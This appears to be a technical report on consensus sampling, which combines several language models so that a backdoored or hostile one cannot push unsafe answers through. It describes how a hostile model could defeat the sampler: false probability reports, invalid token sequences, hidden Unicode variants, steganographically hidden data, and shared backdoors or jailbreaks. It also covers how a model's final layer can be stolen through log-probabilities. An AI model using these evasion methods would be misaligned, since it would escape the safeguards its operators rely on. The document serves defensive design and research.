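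Suppose two models each have a 5 per cent risk of returning an unsafe answer and a third always returns one. Picking a model at random then gives an unsafe answer 37 per cent of the time. Consensus sampling guarantees a lower risk than this only up to R = 7. If the first two models each have a risk of one in a billion, it guarantees a lower risk than random picking until R reaches about 333 million.

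More draws don't help much when Z is extremely small. Narang and colleagues trained one model to begin every answer with "Eagle:" and another to begin with "Topaz:". They combined the two with s = 1 and allowed up to 64 draws per request. The sampler rejected all 4,096 answers it drew and abstained on all 64 requests. The models had otherwise learned the same task, but each assigned the other's first word such a low probability that hardly any complete answer could pass.

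Repeated requests also count towards R. A user who gets no answer and resends the prompt gives the sampler another R draws, so three attempts with R = 5 have the same risk limit as one attempt with R = 15. If users can resubmit freely, the limit is 1/Z times the safe models' average risk, whatever the value of R. R also limits how much information a hostile model can pass through the sampler, which is another reason to count the draws.

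### Why not return the best rejected draw

In the variant from *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, returning a rejected draw instead of abstaining adds a term to the limit on risk:

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that the forced answer is unsafe. The paper's proof treats the added term as negligible because Z is above zero and R can grow. That works only if R is much larger than 1/Z. If Z is one in a million and R is 20, the sampler forces an answer more than 99.99 per cent of the time. In the three-model example with R = 5, where Z is large, the variant returns X about 2 per cent of the time, against 0.21 per cent for the sampler that abstains and a guaranteed limit of 0.5 per cent.

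The paper's own tests, which used simulated groups of models with probabilities based on the outputs of three Qwen models, support this. When fewer than half of the models were hostile, consensus sampling abstained on 71.8 per cent of requests. Abstention was therefore the most common outcome, although the proof treats its probability as negligible. The paper measures success by the "safe rate", the share of requests that end with an answer from a safe model. The variant raised this from 20.4 to 82.9 per cent, which *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* presents as a large gain in safety.

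But the safe rate counts an abstention as a failure. Subtracting the safe answers and the abstentions from the total leaves the answers that came from hostile models. Consensus sampling returned such answers for 7.8 per cent of requests, and the variant for 17.1 per cent. When the hostile models colluded, the figures were 15.6 and 32.1 per cent. The variant therefore returned about twice as many answers from hostile models, though such answers aren't always unsafe. It suits applications where abstaining is worse than giving a bad answer, but people would rarely install this kind of sampler for those.

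### What each answer costs

In each draw, one model generates an answer and the other k − 1 score it. The generating model has already computed its own token probabilities, so the program only has to save them. A request therefore needs at most R generations and R × (k − 1) scorings. In the example with R = 5, the maximum is 5 generations and 10 scorings, and the average is 2.1 generations and 4.2 scorings. Scoring is usually much faster than generating, because a language model can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once but has to generate new ones one after another. The operator must still keep all k models in memory or pay for access to each.

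Abstentions take the most compute because they always use all R draws. In the test with four copies of Qwen, one of which had learned bad advice, the sampler with s = 1 abstained on 78 of 80 requests and returned answers to the other two. The abstentions alone took 1,560 generated answers and 4,680 scorings.

An operator who cares more about speed than computation can make all R draws at the same time and return the accepted draw that comes first in a fixed order. The output distribution stays the same, and the user waits only about as long as the slowest draw takes to generate and score. With R = 5 in the example, this means generating five answers every time instead of 2.1 on average.

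All these calculations assume that each model samples from the probabilities it reports. If a hostile model draws X but reports a very low probability for it, the denominator of the acceptance ratio shrinks, and the sampler may accept X far too often.

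## Checking that the models supply usable probabilities

The safety proof for consensus sampling holds only if the score each model assigns to an answer equals its actual probability of producing that answer. Ordinary language-model software can violate this condition in several ways, and a hostile model can violate it too.

### Scores that don't match the draws

In the three-model example with s set to 2, model 3 always returns the unsafe answer X. If it reports a probability of 0.001 for X instead of 1, and zero for everything else, all three scores for X are 0.001. The average of the two smallest then equals the average of all three, so the sampler accepts every X it draws. The first draw alone returns X 33.4 per cent of the time. With R = 5, the sampler returns X 43 per cent of the time, although the guarantee appears to limit this to 0.5 per cent.

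Kalai and colleagues exclude such misreporting from their analysis, but they point out that a program can easily check whether next-token probabilities sum to 1. This check would catch model 3 here, because its reported probabilities sum to only 0.001. It would not catch a version of model 3 that always outputs X but reports a copy of model 1's probabilities, which do sum to 1.

The operator's program therefore has to sample the tokens itself. At each step it gets the whole next-token distribution from the model, checks that the probabilities sum to 1, samples a token from it and saves that token's probability. If model 3 assigns X a probability of 0.001, the program draws X from it once in a thousand times on average, so the reported probability is the true one.

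An image experiment in a later version of Kalai and colleagues' paper shows how much consensus sampling depends on using the right probability. Two sources generated ordinary pictures with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as tokens. The third used the same model with Zamir's method to hide a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture. For a given prompt and key, the third source always produced the same picture, so the team gave that picture a probability of 1 and every other picture 0. Over 30 prompts with s set to 2, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, and with R = 4 it never abstained.

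If the team had instead scored the third source with Janus's ordinary probabilities, each picture's three scores would have been equal. The sampler would have accepted every draw, and on average a third of the pictures would have carried a card number. An operator makes this mistake when they take scores from a network but another program, such as a provider's sampling code, chooses the tokens.

The guarantee can fail completely only if the reported score is too low for the model that generated the answer or too high for a safe model. Suppose neither error occurs, but the remaining scores may be wrong in any way. Let g(y) be the average of the s smallest reported scores.

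1. The sampler picks a given hostile model with probability 1/k. If that model produces y with probability p, the average of all k scores is at least p/k. The chance that the sampler picks this model, draws y and accepts it is therefore at most (1/k) × p × g(y)/(p/k), which equals g(y).
2. g(y) is at most the safe models' average probability for y, because none of their scores is too high.
3. The sampler draws y from one of the safe models with probability s/k times their average, and it can't accept y more often than it draws it.

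Adding these up over the k − s hostile models and the s safe ones shows that the risk is at most R × (k − s + s/k) times the safe models' average risk. With three models and s = 2, this limit is 5/3 of the earlier one. A hostile model that gives false scores only for other models' draws can therefore do little harm, provided that the program keeps the true probabilities for the hostile model's own draws.

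### Different tokenizers

Models from different developers usually divide text into different tokens. Consensus sampling can still combine such models because it compares whole answers. The program converts the sampled tokens back into text, and each model scores that text using its own tokenizer.

Computing a text's probability is difficult because the text can be divided into tokens in many ways. The word "world" has four places where a tokenizer could cut it, which allows up to 16 divisions if all the pieces are in the vocabulary. A model can produce the word through any of these divisions, so the word's full probability is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. The number of divisions grows exponentially with the length of the text. The usual tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order, so each text has one standard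 division. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this division valid and all others invalid. Developers train models only on valid divisions.

A hostile model can exploit invalid token sequences. Suppose it almost always produces the text X, but as an invalid sequence. A program that re-encodes X to score it will get the valid sequence, to which the model gives a tiny probability. The program's score for X under the model that produced it is then far too low, even though every next-token distribution is genuine and sums to 1.

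The remedy is to re-encode every drawn answer and discard it if the tokens differ from those drawn. Each model can then return a given text through only one token sequence, and the score is exactly that sequence's probability. As with a content filter, the discarded draws must count towards R.

Discarding answers that contain invalid tokens wastes little computation when the answers are short, but a lot when they are long. Hayase and colleagues measured how much the average log-probability of ordinary text improves when a program rules out invalid tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, the gain was about 0.0002 per byte in natural logarithms. If the same rate holds for the model's own text, about a third of 2,000-byte answers would contain an invalid token, compared with about 44 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter version. The operator can avoid this waste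 by removing invalid tokens before each draw and rescaling the remaining probabilities, as long as the scores use the rescaled values too. Hayase and colleagues note that earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether invalid sequences carry a meaningful share of a model's probability.

The validity check should run at the end of the answer, because a program that checks each token as it arrives may reject valid text. In the OLMo 2 tokenizer, for example, two single-space tokens in a row are invalid because the tokenizer has a token for two spaces, but the same two tokens followed by the digit 0 are valid.

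Some tokenizers also normalize text before splitting it into tokens. An accented letter can have two byte encodings that look the same on screen, and a model whose tokenizer converts one into the other assigns the full probability to both versions. A text with 20 accented letters has about a million such versions. A hostile model could hide a 20-bit message in the choice of version, and the safe models would score every version highly, which is the second kind of dangerous error. To prevent this, the program can convert every answer to one standard encoding before scoring and returning it.

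### Where the prompt ends

A related problem occurs when the models continue a text instead of replying to a message. The end of the prompt forces a token boundary, even in the middle of a word. Hayase and colleagues give OLMo 2 1B the prompt "Hello wor", for which "ld" is the obvious continuation. Because "world" appeared in the training data only as a single token, the model gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, compared with 0.03 for "world" after "Hello" alone. Chat systems usually avoid this problem because a special token separates the prompt from the reply, so no ordinary token could span the boundary.

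Here the safe models' scores are too low, which mostly leads to abstention. ByteSampler, a program by Hayase and colleagues, corrects the scores by working with bytes instead of tokens. It builds a tree of all valid token sequences that cover the prompt, including those whose last token extends past its end. Adding up the probabilities of these sequences gives the probability that a text begins with the prompt. Grouping the sequences by the first byte after the prompt gives the probability of each next byte.

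The tree stays small because only the last few tokens of the prompt branch. The division of the earlier text into tokens is already fixed. On 100-character extracts, ByteSampler needed an average of 0.72 more tokens of computation than ordinary encoding. An earlier exact method that also covers the invalid sequences would have needed about 2 × 10³⁰.

When OLMo 2 1B predicted text one character at a time from prompts cut off at random points, it needed 6.94 bits per character with ordinary encoding and 0.87 with ByteSampler. The original model needed 0.85 when predicting whole tokens. Writing one byte at a time is slow, though: Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, took 13.7 seconds to write 512 bytes instead of 2.85. For consensus sampling, ByteSampler only needs to correct the boundary and can then draw ordinary tokens, which took 2.84 seconds in the same test.

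ByteSampler works with the tokenizers of many open models, including Llama 3 and 4, Qwen 1 to 3, several DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. It doesn't support Gemma 1 to 3 or Kimi K2. When models have different special tokens, ByteSampler automatically matches the ones that begin and end a text, but the operator may have to specify which others mean the same thing.

Methods that combine models at every token need a common vocabulary, which bytes can provide. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses ByteSampler for this, and *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also combines models byte by byte. Another approach is to merge the models' vocabularies into one and average the next-token probabilities over it.

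Merged vocabularies work badly for long texts. In *When to Ensemble*, Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025) give the example of a combined model that starts the word "Sofia" with the token "So", although one of its models treats the whole word as a single token. That model then has to continue from a split it never saw in training, and its next prediction is often garbage. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems that need written working, UniTE, which merges vocabularies, solved 59.6 per cent, while the better of its two models alone solved 74.8 per cent. When Yun and colleagues combined the models only where their token boundaries matched, the score rose to 77.6 per cent.

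Even when the models' token boundaries match, averaging their probabilities token by token doesn't give the average of their probabilities for the complete text. Chan and colleagues call token-by-token averaging a biased approximation. For consensus sampling, encoding each finished answer separately for each model is simpler and exact.

### Temperature and truncation

Operators rarely sample from a model's unmodified probabilities. The most common adjustment is temperature, T, which raises every next-token probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A low temperature makes likely tokens even more likely. Kalai and colleagues note that a program can compute scores at any temperature. The program has to rescale at every token, because dividing the whole answer's log-probability by T skips this step.

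Drawing at one temperature and scoring at another is dangerous. Suppose a hostile model gives each of the 100 tokens of X a probability of 0.6 and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over 10,000 alternatives. At a temperature of 1, X has an output probability of about 7 × 10⁻²³. At 0.5, each token of X has a probability of 0.99996, so the model produces X 99.6 per cent of the time. If the program draws X from this model at 0.5 but scores it at 1, the model's score for X is too low by a factor of more than 10²².

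Temperature also affects how often the sampler abstains. If, at a temperature of 1, one model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the models' overlap is 0.8. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the overlap to about 0.62. At a temperature of zero, each model always picks its most likely token, so every text has a probability of 0 or 1, and two models overlap only if they write the same text.

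Truncation is the other common adjustment. With top-p sampling, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, for example 0.95, sets all others to zero and rescales. If the scores are truncated, one honest model can rule out another's answer by giving it zero probability. This affects long answers most, because a single token outside the kept set makes the whole answer's probability zero. If 1 in 100 of the tokens that one model draws lies outside the set that another model keeps, a 300-token answer has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting a nonzero probability from the second model.

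If the program truncates the draws but not the scores, the guarantee weakens instead. Rescaling can raise each token's probability by a factor of up to 1/0.95, so over 300 tokens the drawing model's score could be too low by a factor of up to 4.8 million. The simplest solution is to switch truncation off for both.

Providers may apply settings that the user can't see. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user claims that OpenAI fixed top-p at 0.98 for earlier GPT-5 models and may now silently ignore other values. OpenAI has not confirmed this in the thread. If the claim is true and the reported probabilities don't account for the truncation, the score for a 300-token answer could be too low by a factor of up to about 430.

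With ByteSampler, the operator must also choose whether to apply these adjustments to tokens or to bytes, because the results differ. In Hayase and colleagues' coding test, a small Qwen3 model at a temperature of 0.7 solved 81 per cent of problems when they applied the temperature to bytes and 79 per cent when they applied it to tokens. Consensus sampling works with either choice if the operator uses the same one for drawing and scoring.

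### Numerical differences

Running the same model twice on the same text can give slightly different probabilities. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The order can depend on the hardware, how many requests the computer processes together, and whether the model is writing an answer token by token or scoring it all at once.

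The differences are small for one token but add up. Suppose each token's base-2 log-probability is off by about 0.01. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and over 1,000 tokens they typically total about 0.3, which changes the output's probability by about a quarter. If they all have the same sign, they total 10, which changes it by a factor of 1,024. Same-sign errors can occur when the operator samples from a compressed copy of a model, which needs less memory, and scores with the original.

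Saving the probabilities when the program draws the tokens removes the most dangerous of these errors, because the drawing model's score then uses the same numbers it used to pick them. The other models' scores still contain rounding errors. If every score is within a factor of c of its true value, the average of the s smallest scores can be too high by up to a factor of c, and the average of all k too low by up to the same factor. The limit on risk therefore rises by a factor of at most c², which is a 56 per cent increase for c = 1.25 and about a millionfold increase for c = 1,024.

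The operator can measure c by drawing several hundred answers from each model, scoring them again under normal operating conditions, and comparing the new totals with the saved ones. The test should include answers as long as the longest the sampler will return. Differences that grow in proportion to length suggest a systematic mismatch, such as a wrong temperature or a different copy of the model, which the operator should fix before relying on any limit.

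### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write a long reasoning text before their answer. The answer's probability is then a sum over every reasoning text z that the model might have written:

p(y) = sum over z of p(z) × p(y given z)

Each term is easy to compute, but nobody can add up all the terms, because there are far too many possible reasoning texts.

One solution is to treat the reasoning and the answer as a single output. The guarantee still holds, since the risk of an unsafe answer is the total probability of all outputs that end in one. However, the sampler abstains far more often. Two models that always answer "42" but reason in different words have an overlap of 1 if the sampler compares answers and 0 if it compares whole outputs. Small differences between the models at each token also compound over a long reasoning text. Each model must also be able to read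 and score the others' reasoning.

The operator could instead estimate p(y) by sampling. The program draws, say, 100 new reasoning texts from a model and averages the probabilities the model gives y after each one. The estimate is correct on average, but a hostile model can make it fail. Suppose model 3 has a million equally likely reasoning texts, each of which leads with certainty to a different unsafe answer. Each of these answers then has a probability of one in a million under model 3, and 10⁻¹⁵ under each of models 1 and 2. With correct scores and s set to 2, the sampler accepts such an answer about 3 times in a billion.

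When the program uses the estimate and draws an unsafe answer from model 3, it then tries 100 new reasoning texts, which almost never lead to that answer. It therefore scores model 3 at zero in 99.99 per cent of cases. The two smallest scores are then 0 and 10⁻¹⁵, and the acceptance probability is 0.75. A quarter of all first draws return an unsafe answer. The underestimate has the same effect as a false report, even though every number model 3 supplied was true.

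The program can repair this by collecting 100 reasoning texts from each model in advance and using the same texts for drawing and scoring. To draw from a model, it picks one of that model's 100 texts at random and draws an answer that follows it. To score an answer, it averages the probabilities that the model gives the answer after each of the 100 texts. The program can compute these averages exactly, and they are the true probabilities of its draws, so the original proof applies. Averaged over the choice of reasoning texts, these scores equal the model's own probabilities, so the limit is still R times the safe models' average risk. In the example, model 3's score for its own answer is now at least 0.01, and the sampler accepts such an answer only about 3 times in 10 trillion.

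This works well when the final answer is short. For example, if three models each write 100 reasoning texts and always answer "42" after 90, 80 and none of them respectively, and never after the rest, the score for "42" is 0.4 and the sampler accepts it 71 per cent of the time. When the answer is long and its wording depends on the reasoning, that exact wording will rarely be likely after another model's 100 texts, so the sampler will usually abstain. With three models, the method also needs 300 reasoning texts before the first draw.

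Giving all the models the same reasoning text would avoid most of this work, but the text would become part of the prompt. The guarantee would then hold only if the safe models stayed safe when given reasoning that a hostile model may have written.

### What log-probabilities reveal about a model

An operator who downloads a model's weights can run all these checks. If a model runs only on a provider's computers, the provider decides which probabilities to release, and it has reasons to release only a few.

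One reason is that log-probabilities reveal part of the model's design. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies an internal vector of d numbers by a fixed matrix to get a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while d may be only a few thousand, so the scores can't vary independently. For example, if d is 1 and the matrix for a three-token vocabulary contains 1, 2 and −1, an internal number h gives raw scores of h, 2h and −h. For any one prompt, log-probabilities differ from raw scores by the same amount for every token, so the second token's log-probability minus the first's is h, and the third's minus the first's is −2h. Anyone who sees the same ratio between these differences across several prompts can conclude that d is 1 and work out the matrix up to scale and an added constant. With a real model, this takes a few thousand prompts.

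In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For under $20 in requests, they recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada (d = 1,024) and babbage (d = 2,048). They also determined d for the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's interface returned only the few most likely tokens, but users could add a bias to any token and so push each one in turn into the visible list. OpenAI then changed the interface so that a bias no longer alters the returned log-probabilities.

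The matrix is a small part of a model and is not enough to copy it. Log-probabilities also help competitors more directly, because a new model learns more from the full list of alternatives at each token than from the one token the original model produced.

### Which providers return log-probabilities

Access to log-probabilities has narrowed as providers have moved to reasoning models. OpenAI's older models still supply them. A user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirms that requesting 20 log-probabilities per token works with GPT-4.1 nano. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that the interface does not support log-probabilities for reasoning models. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, this has been the case since o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

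Models whose reasoning the user can switch off are an exception. The thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that both models return log-probabilities with reasoning off, but return an empty list if the user also requires the answer to follow a fixed data format. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for the company's most capable model, lists five levels of reasoning from low to max and no way to turn it off. According to LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to many providers, the model rejects a reasoning setting of "none", so users can't set the temperature either. If OpenAI's rule for reasoning models still applies, GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities.

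In July 2025, Google announced that Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud service, would return the probability of each chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Some users have since reported losing this feature. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user found that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro began rejecting requests for probabilities from one day to the next, and another said that Gemini 2.5 had also stopped returning them. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, got no probabilities from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash but reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash still provides them. Most of this evidence comes from users, and the accounts of Gemini 2.5 conflict, so an operator should test the exact model and interface before designing a sampler around them.

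Even 20 log-probabilities per token are not enough for consensus sampling. The interface returns them for text the model has just written, but the sampler must also score answers from other models. If the user can supply the start of the reply, a program can score another model's answer one token at a time, which takes 300 requests for a 300-token answer. This method also fails whenever the next token is not among the 20 listed. If that happens for 1 token in 100, only about 5 per cent of 300-token answers get a complete score.

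The program can't check that 20 probabilities sum to 1 either, and the user can't verify that the provider samples from them. The post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI computes the published probabilities separately and hides some tokens, but gives no proof.

A hosted model without log-probabilities can be used if the answers are short enough for the same one to come up more than once. The program sends each model the same prompt 100 times. An answer's score under a model is the share of that model's 100 answers that match it exactly. To draw from a model, the program picks one of its 100 answers at random. The guarantee holds for the same reason as with fixed reasoning texts, and the provider can't report a false score because it doesn't know which answer the program will pick. This is practical for a yes-or-no decision, a multiple-choice answer or a number.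 With pages of text or code, no two answers are likely to match, so the operator needs models whose weights are available and must run them on computers the operator controls.

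## Choosing models that do not fail together

Consensus sampling limits risk to a multiple of the average risk of the s safest models, so it protects the user only on prompts where at least s of the k models are safe. Kalai and colleagues call the assumption that this many models are safe "neither trivial nor inherently justified". They argue that it may still be more realistic to expect some fraction of independently developed models to be safe than to certify any single one. They compare the method to replicated servers, which keep working when a few break. Replication protects against worn-out disks, which fail at different times, but not against a bug in the program that all the servers run. Language models also share public training text, published methods and often each other's output.

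### What a shared cause does

Suppose each of three models is unsafe on 5 per cent of prompts and s is 2. The assumption fails on any prompt where two or three models are unsafe. If they fail independently, this happens on about 0.7 per cent of prompts (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³).

Now suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a cause that all three models share, such as the same poisoned web pages. All three then fail together on 2 per cent of prompts. On the other 98 per cent, each fails independently with probability 0.03/0.98, or about 3.1 per cent, so two or more fail together on a further 0.3 per cent of all prompts. The total is about 2.3 per cent, three times as high as before, although each model still fails on only 5 per cent of prompts.

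Adding models reduces only the independent part.

| Models | s | Assumption fails, all failures independent | Assumption fails, 2 points shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.73% | 2.27% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 2.03% |
| 9 | 5 | 0.003% | 2.00% |

Lowering s doesn't help much either. With three models and s set to 1, the assumption fails only if all three are unsafe. That happens on 1 prompt in 8,000 if the models fail independently, but on 1 in 50 with the shared cause.

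Over many prompts, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most the share of prompts on which the assumption fails, plus R times the safe models' average risk. If that risk is one in a billion and R is 8, the second term is 8 in a billion, negligible next to the first term of 2.3 per cent. Removing a shared cause of failure therefore improves safety far more than adjusting R.

Failing models are most dangerous when they go wrong in the same way on the same prompt. If they fail differently, the sampler may still abstain. Suppose model 1 always returns the unsafe answer X, model 2 always returns a different unsafe answer, Y, and model 3 gives each of them a probability of 0.001. With s = 2, X and Y each score 0.0005, the average of their two lowest probabilities, 0 and 0.001. With R = 5, the sampler returns one of them 0.5 per cent of the time and otherwise abstains. If models 1 and 2 both always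 return X, the sampler returns X 97 per cent of the time.

### How alike current models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake. It compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

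A shared developer added about 7 points to this rate on Hugging Face, and a shared base architecture added about 8. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, as two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often than an average pair. The best models therefore tend to make the same mistakes, whoever built them. Models from different companies may also have a connection that isn't public. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

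Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that uses the models' probabilities:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option when each draws from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what that probability would be if the models were unrelated but just as accurate. For example, if both models give the right one of four options an average probability of 0.7, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, and found that CAPA rose with accuracy.

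Similarity also distorts models' checks on each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate. An operator who uses a model to vet candidates for safety should choose one unlike them, because a similar model may overlook the faults it shares with them.

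Pairwise failure rates don't determine how often a whole group of models fails. Suppose each of three models fails on half of all prompts, and each pair fails together on a quarter. In one possible case, all three fail on one quarter of the prompts, and a different single model fails on each of the other quarters. In another, no model fails on one quarter, and a different pair fails on each of the others. Every pairwise statistic is the same in both cases, but with s = 2, the assumption fails on 25 per cent of prompts in the first and 75 per cent in the second.

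*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports such a gap among 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 per cent, and the models didn't necessarily give the same wrong answer. Even so, anyone choosing a group should count the prompts on which fewer than s members are safe, rather than rely on an average of pairwise correlations.

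Relying on agreement between models can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on medical questions. When the models could consult reference documents, the group of highly capable open models gave a unanimous wrong answer about 1.4 times as often as the average group.

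All these studies count unintentional errors, mostly on exam questions. Models that give the same wrong answer about Colombian law don't necessarily share a backdoor, so the percentages don't estimate how often the safety assumption fails. The studies do show that separately developed models still have many influences in common, and a planted fault could spread through some of them.

### Traits that pass from model to model

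Many developers train models on other models' output, a practice called distillation. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that the "student" can pick up traits of the "teacher" that the training text never mentions, and named this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard replies that contain anything except three-digit numbers and train the student on the rest. Sometimes the student then names the cat as its favorite animal more often than it did before the training.

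Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that subliminal learning requires teacher and student to start from the same weights, which would protect models built independently. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this on small open models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They compared each student's probability of naming the animal with that of control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows how many runs exceeded every control and how large the increase was in those runs.

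| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore pass between separately trained models, but much more weakly. Removing suspicious content doesn't reliably stop this transfer. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones with the same frequencies, three versions of the Pythia model still showed 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect.

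Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile product of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and report that it disappears when they train all the weights. But Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found no effect in Ministral, one of the model families it tested. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which ordinary prose transmitted a trait between different architectures, so experiments with numbers may understate the risk. These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences, and a backdoor may not spread in the same way. Still, if one candidate model learned from another's output, the operator has reason to doubt that the two will fail independently.

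### Backdoors and jailbreaks

To get a backdoor past the sampler, an attacker must plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models, and those models must respond to it with much the same unsafe answer, as the example with X and Y shows. Suppose five developers train one model each, working separately, s is 3, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting each developer's training. The chance of corrupting at least three models is about 1 in 100,000. If all five are instead fine-tuned versions of one open model, the attacker needs to corrupt only that one, and the chance rises to 1 per cent.

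A jailbreak requires no access to a model's training, and the same one often works on many models. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2019 study for this and give no rates for current models. If a prompt makes each of three models give the same short unsafe answer with probability 0.8, the three scores are equal, and the sampler accepts that answer whenever it is drawn. The sampler then returns the unsafe answer at least 80 per cent of the time, so it is no safer than a single model.

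An average failure rate is also a poor guide to jailbreak risk, because an attacker looks for the prompts on which most of the models fail. The attacker can keep searching for as long as the sampler is in use, whereas someone planting a backdoor has to succeed at several developers before they release their models. When answers are long, jailbroken models may word them so differently that the sampler abstains. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, and the sampler blocks harmless long answers just as readily. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the method will help against jailbreaks only once better safety training has made the individual models more resistant.

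### Different models, different wording

Models from different groups or training methods are more likely to fail independently, but they also tend to word their answers differently, which makes the sampler abstain. Vyas and colleagues found little overlap on long answers even between models trained with the same methods. The three sound copies of Qwen that Narang and colleagues combined agreed closely because they were trained on the same data, but an error in that data would have affected all three.

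A difference in style reduces the overlap between two models less when each model adapts to the text so far. Suppose a text has 20 places for an optional comma, and one model uses it 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. If each model's choices are independent, the overlap is about 8 in a million. If each model repeats its first choice throughout, the overlap is 0.2. Kalai and colleagues expect good models to behave more like the second case, since a model that has written half a text in one style is likely to continue in it.

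Some differences in models' wording don't make their failures more independent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity with a file compressor, which needs less space to store two texts together when the texts share patterns. They repeated the measurement with the characters in random order to separate differences in how the models arrange text from differences in which characters they use. They also counted shared wrong answers on ten sets of test questions, correcting for chance and for wrong options that most models tend to choose.

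Pairs that differed most in arrangement had 48 per cent fewer excess shared errors than the most similar pairs. Differences in meaning were almost unrelated to shared errors, and pairs whose texts were further apart overall had slightly more shared failures. This suggests that an operator could get different models to agree more often by having them follow the same format, without losing much independence. The evidence is only a correlation between pairs, though, and Tieman and Markou have not tested whether groups chosen by their measure work better.

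### What each kind of difference buys

Choosing models from different developers mainly protects against a breach or a dishonest employee at one company. It makes the models' ordinary mistakes only slightly more independent. In Chen's tests, the average correlation between models' errors fell from 0.53 within a developer's family to 0.46 across families on a mix of tasks, and from 0.40 to 0.38 on a harder set. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that vendor names are weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public text and build on common base models.

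The operator should therefore trace each model's ancestry and count related models as one. Suppose three of five models share a base that may be compromised. The guarantee then requires s to be at most 2, but at that setting the three related models can block every answer. If the operator drops two of them, three models remain, of which at most one can be compromised. With s = 2, the guarantee holds for this smaller group, and no single model can block an answer.

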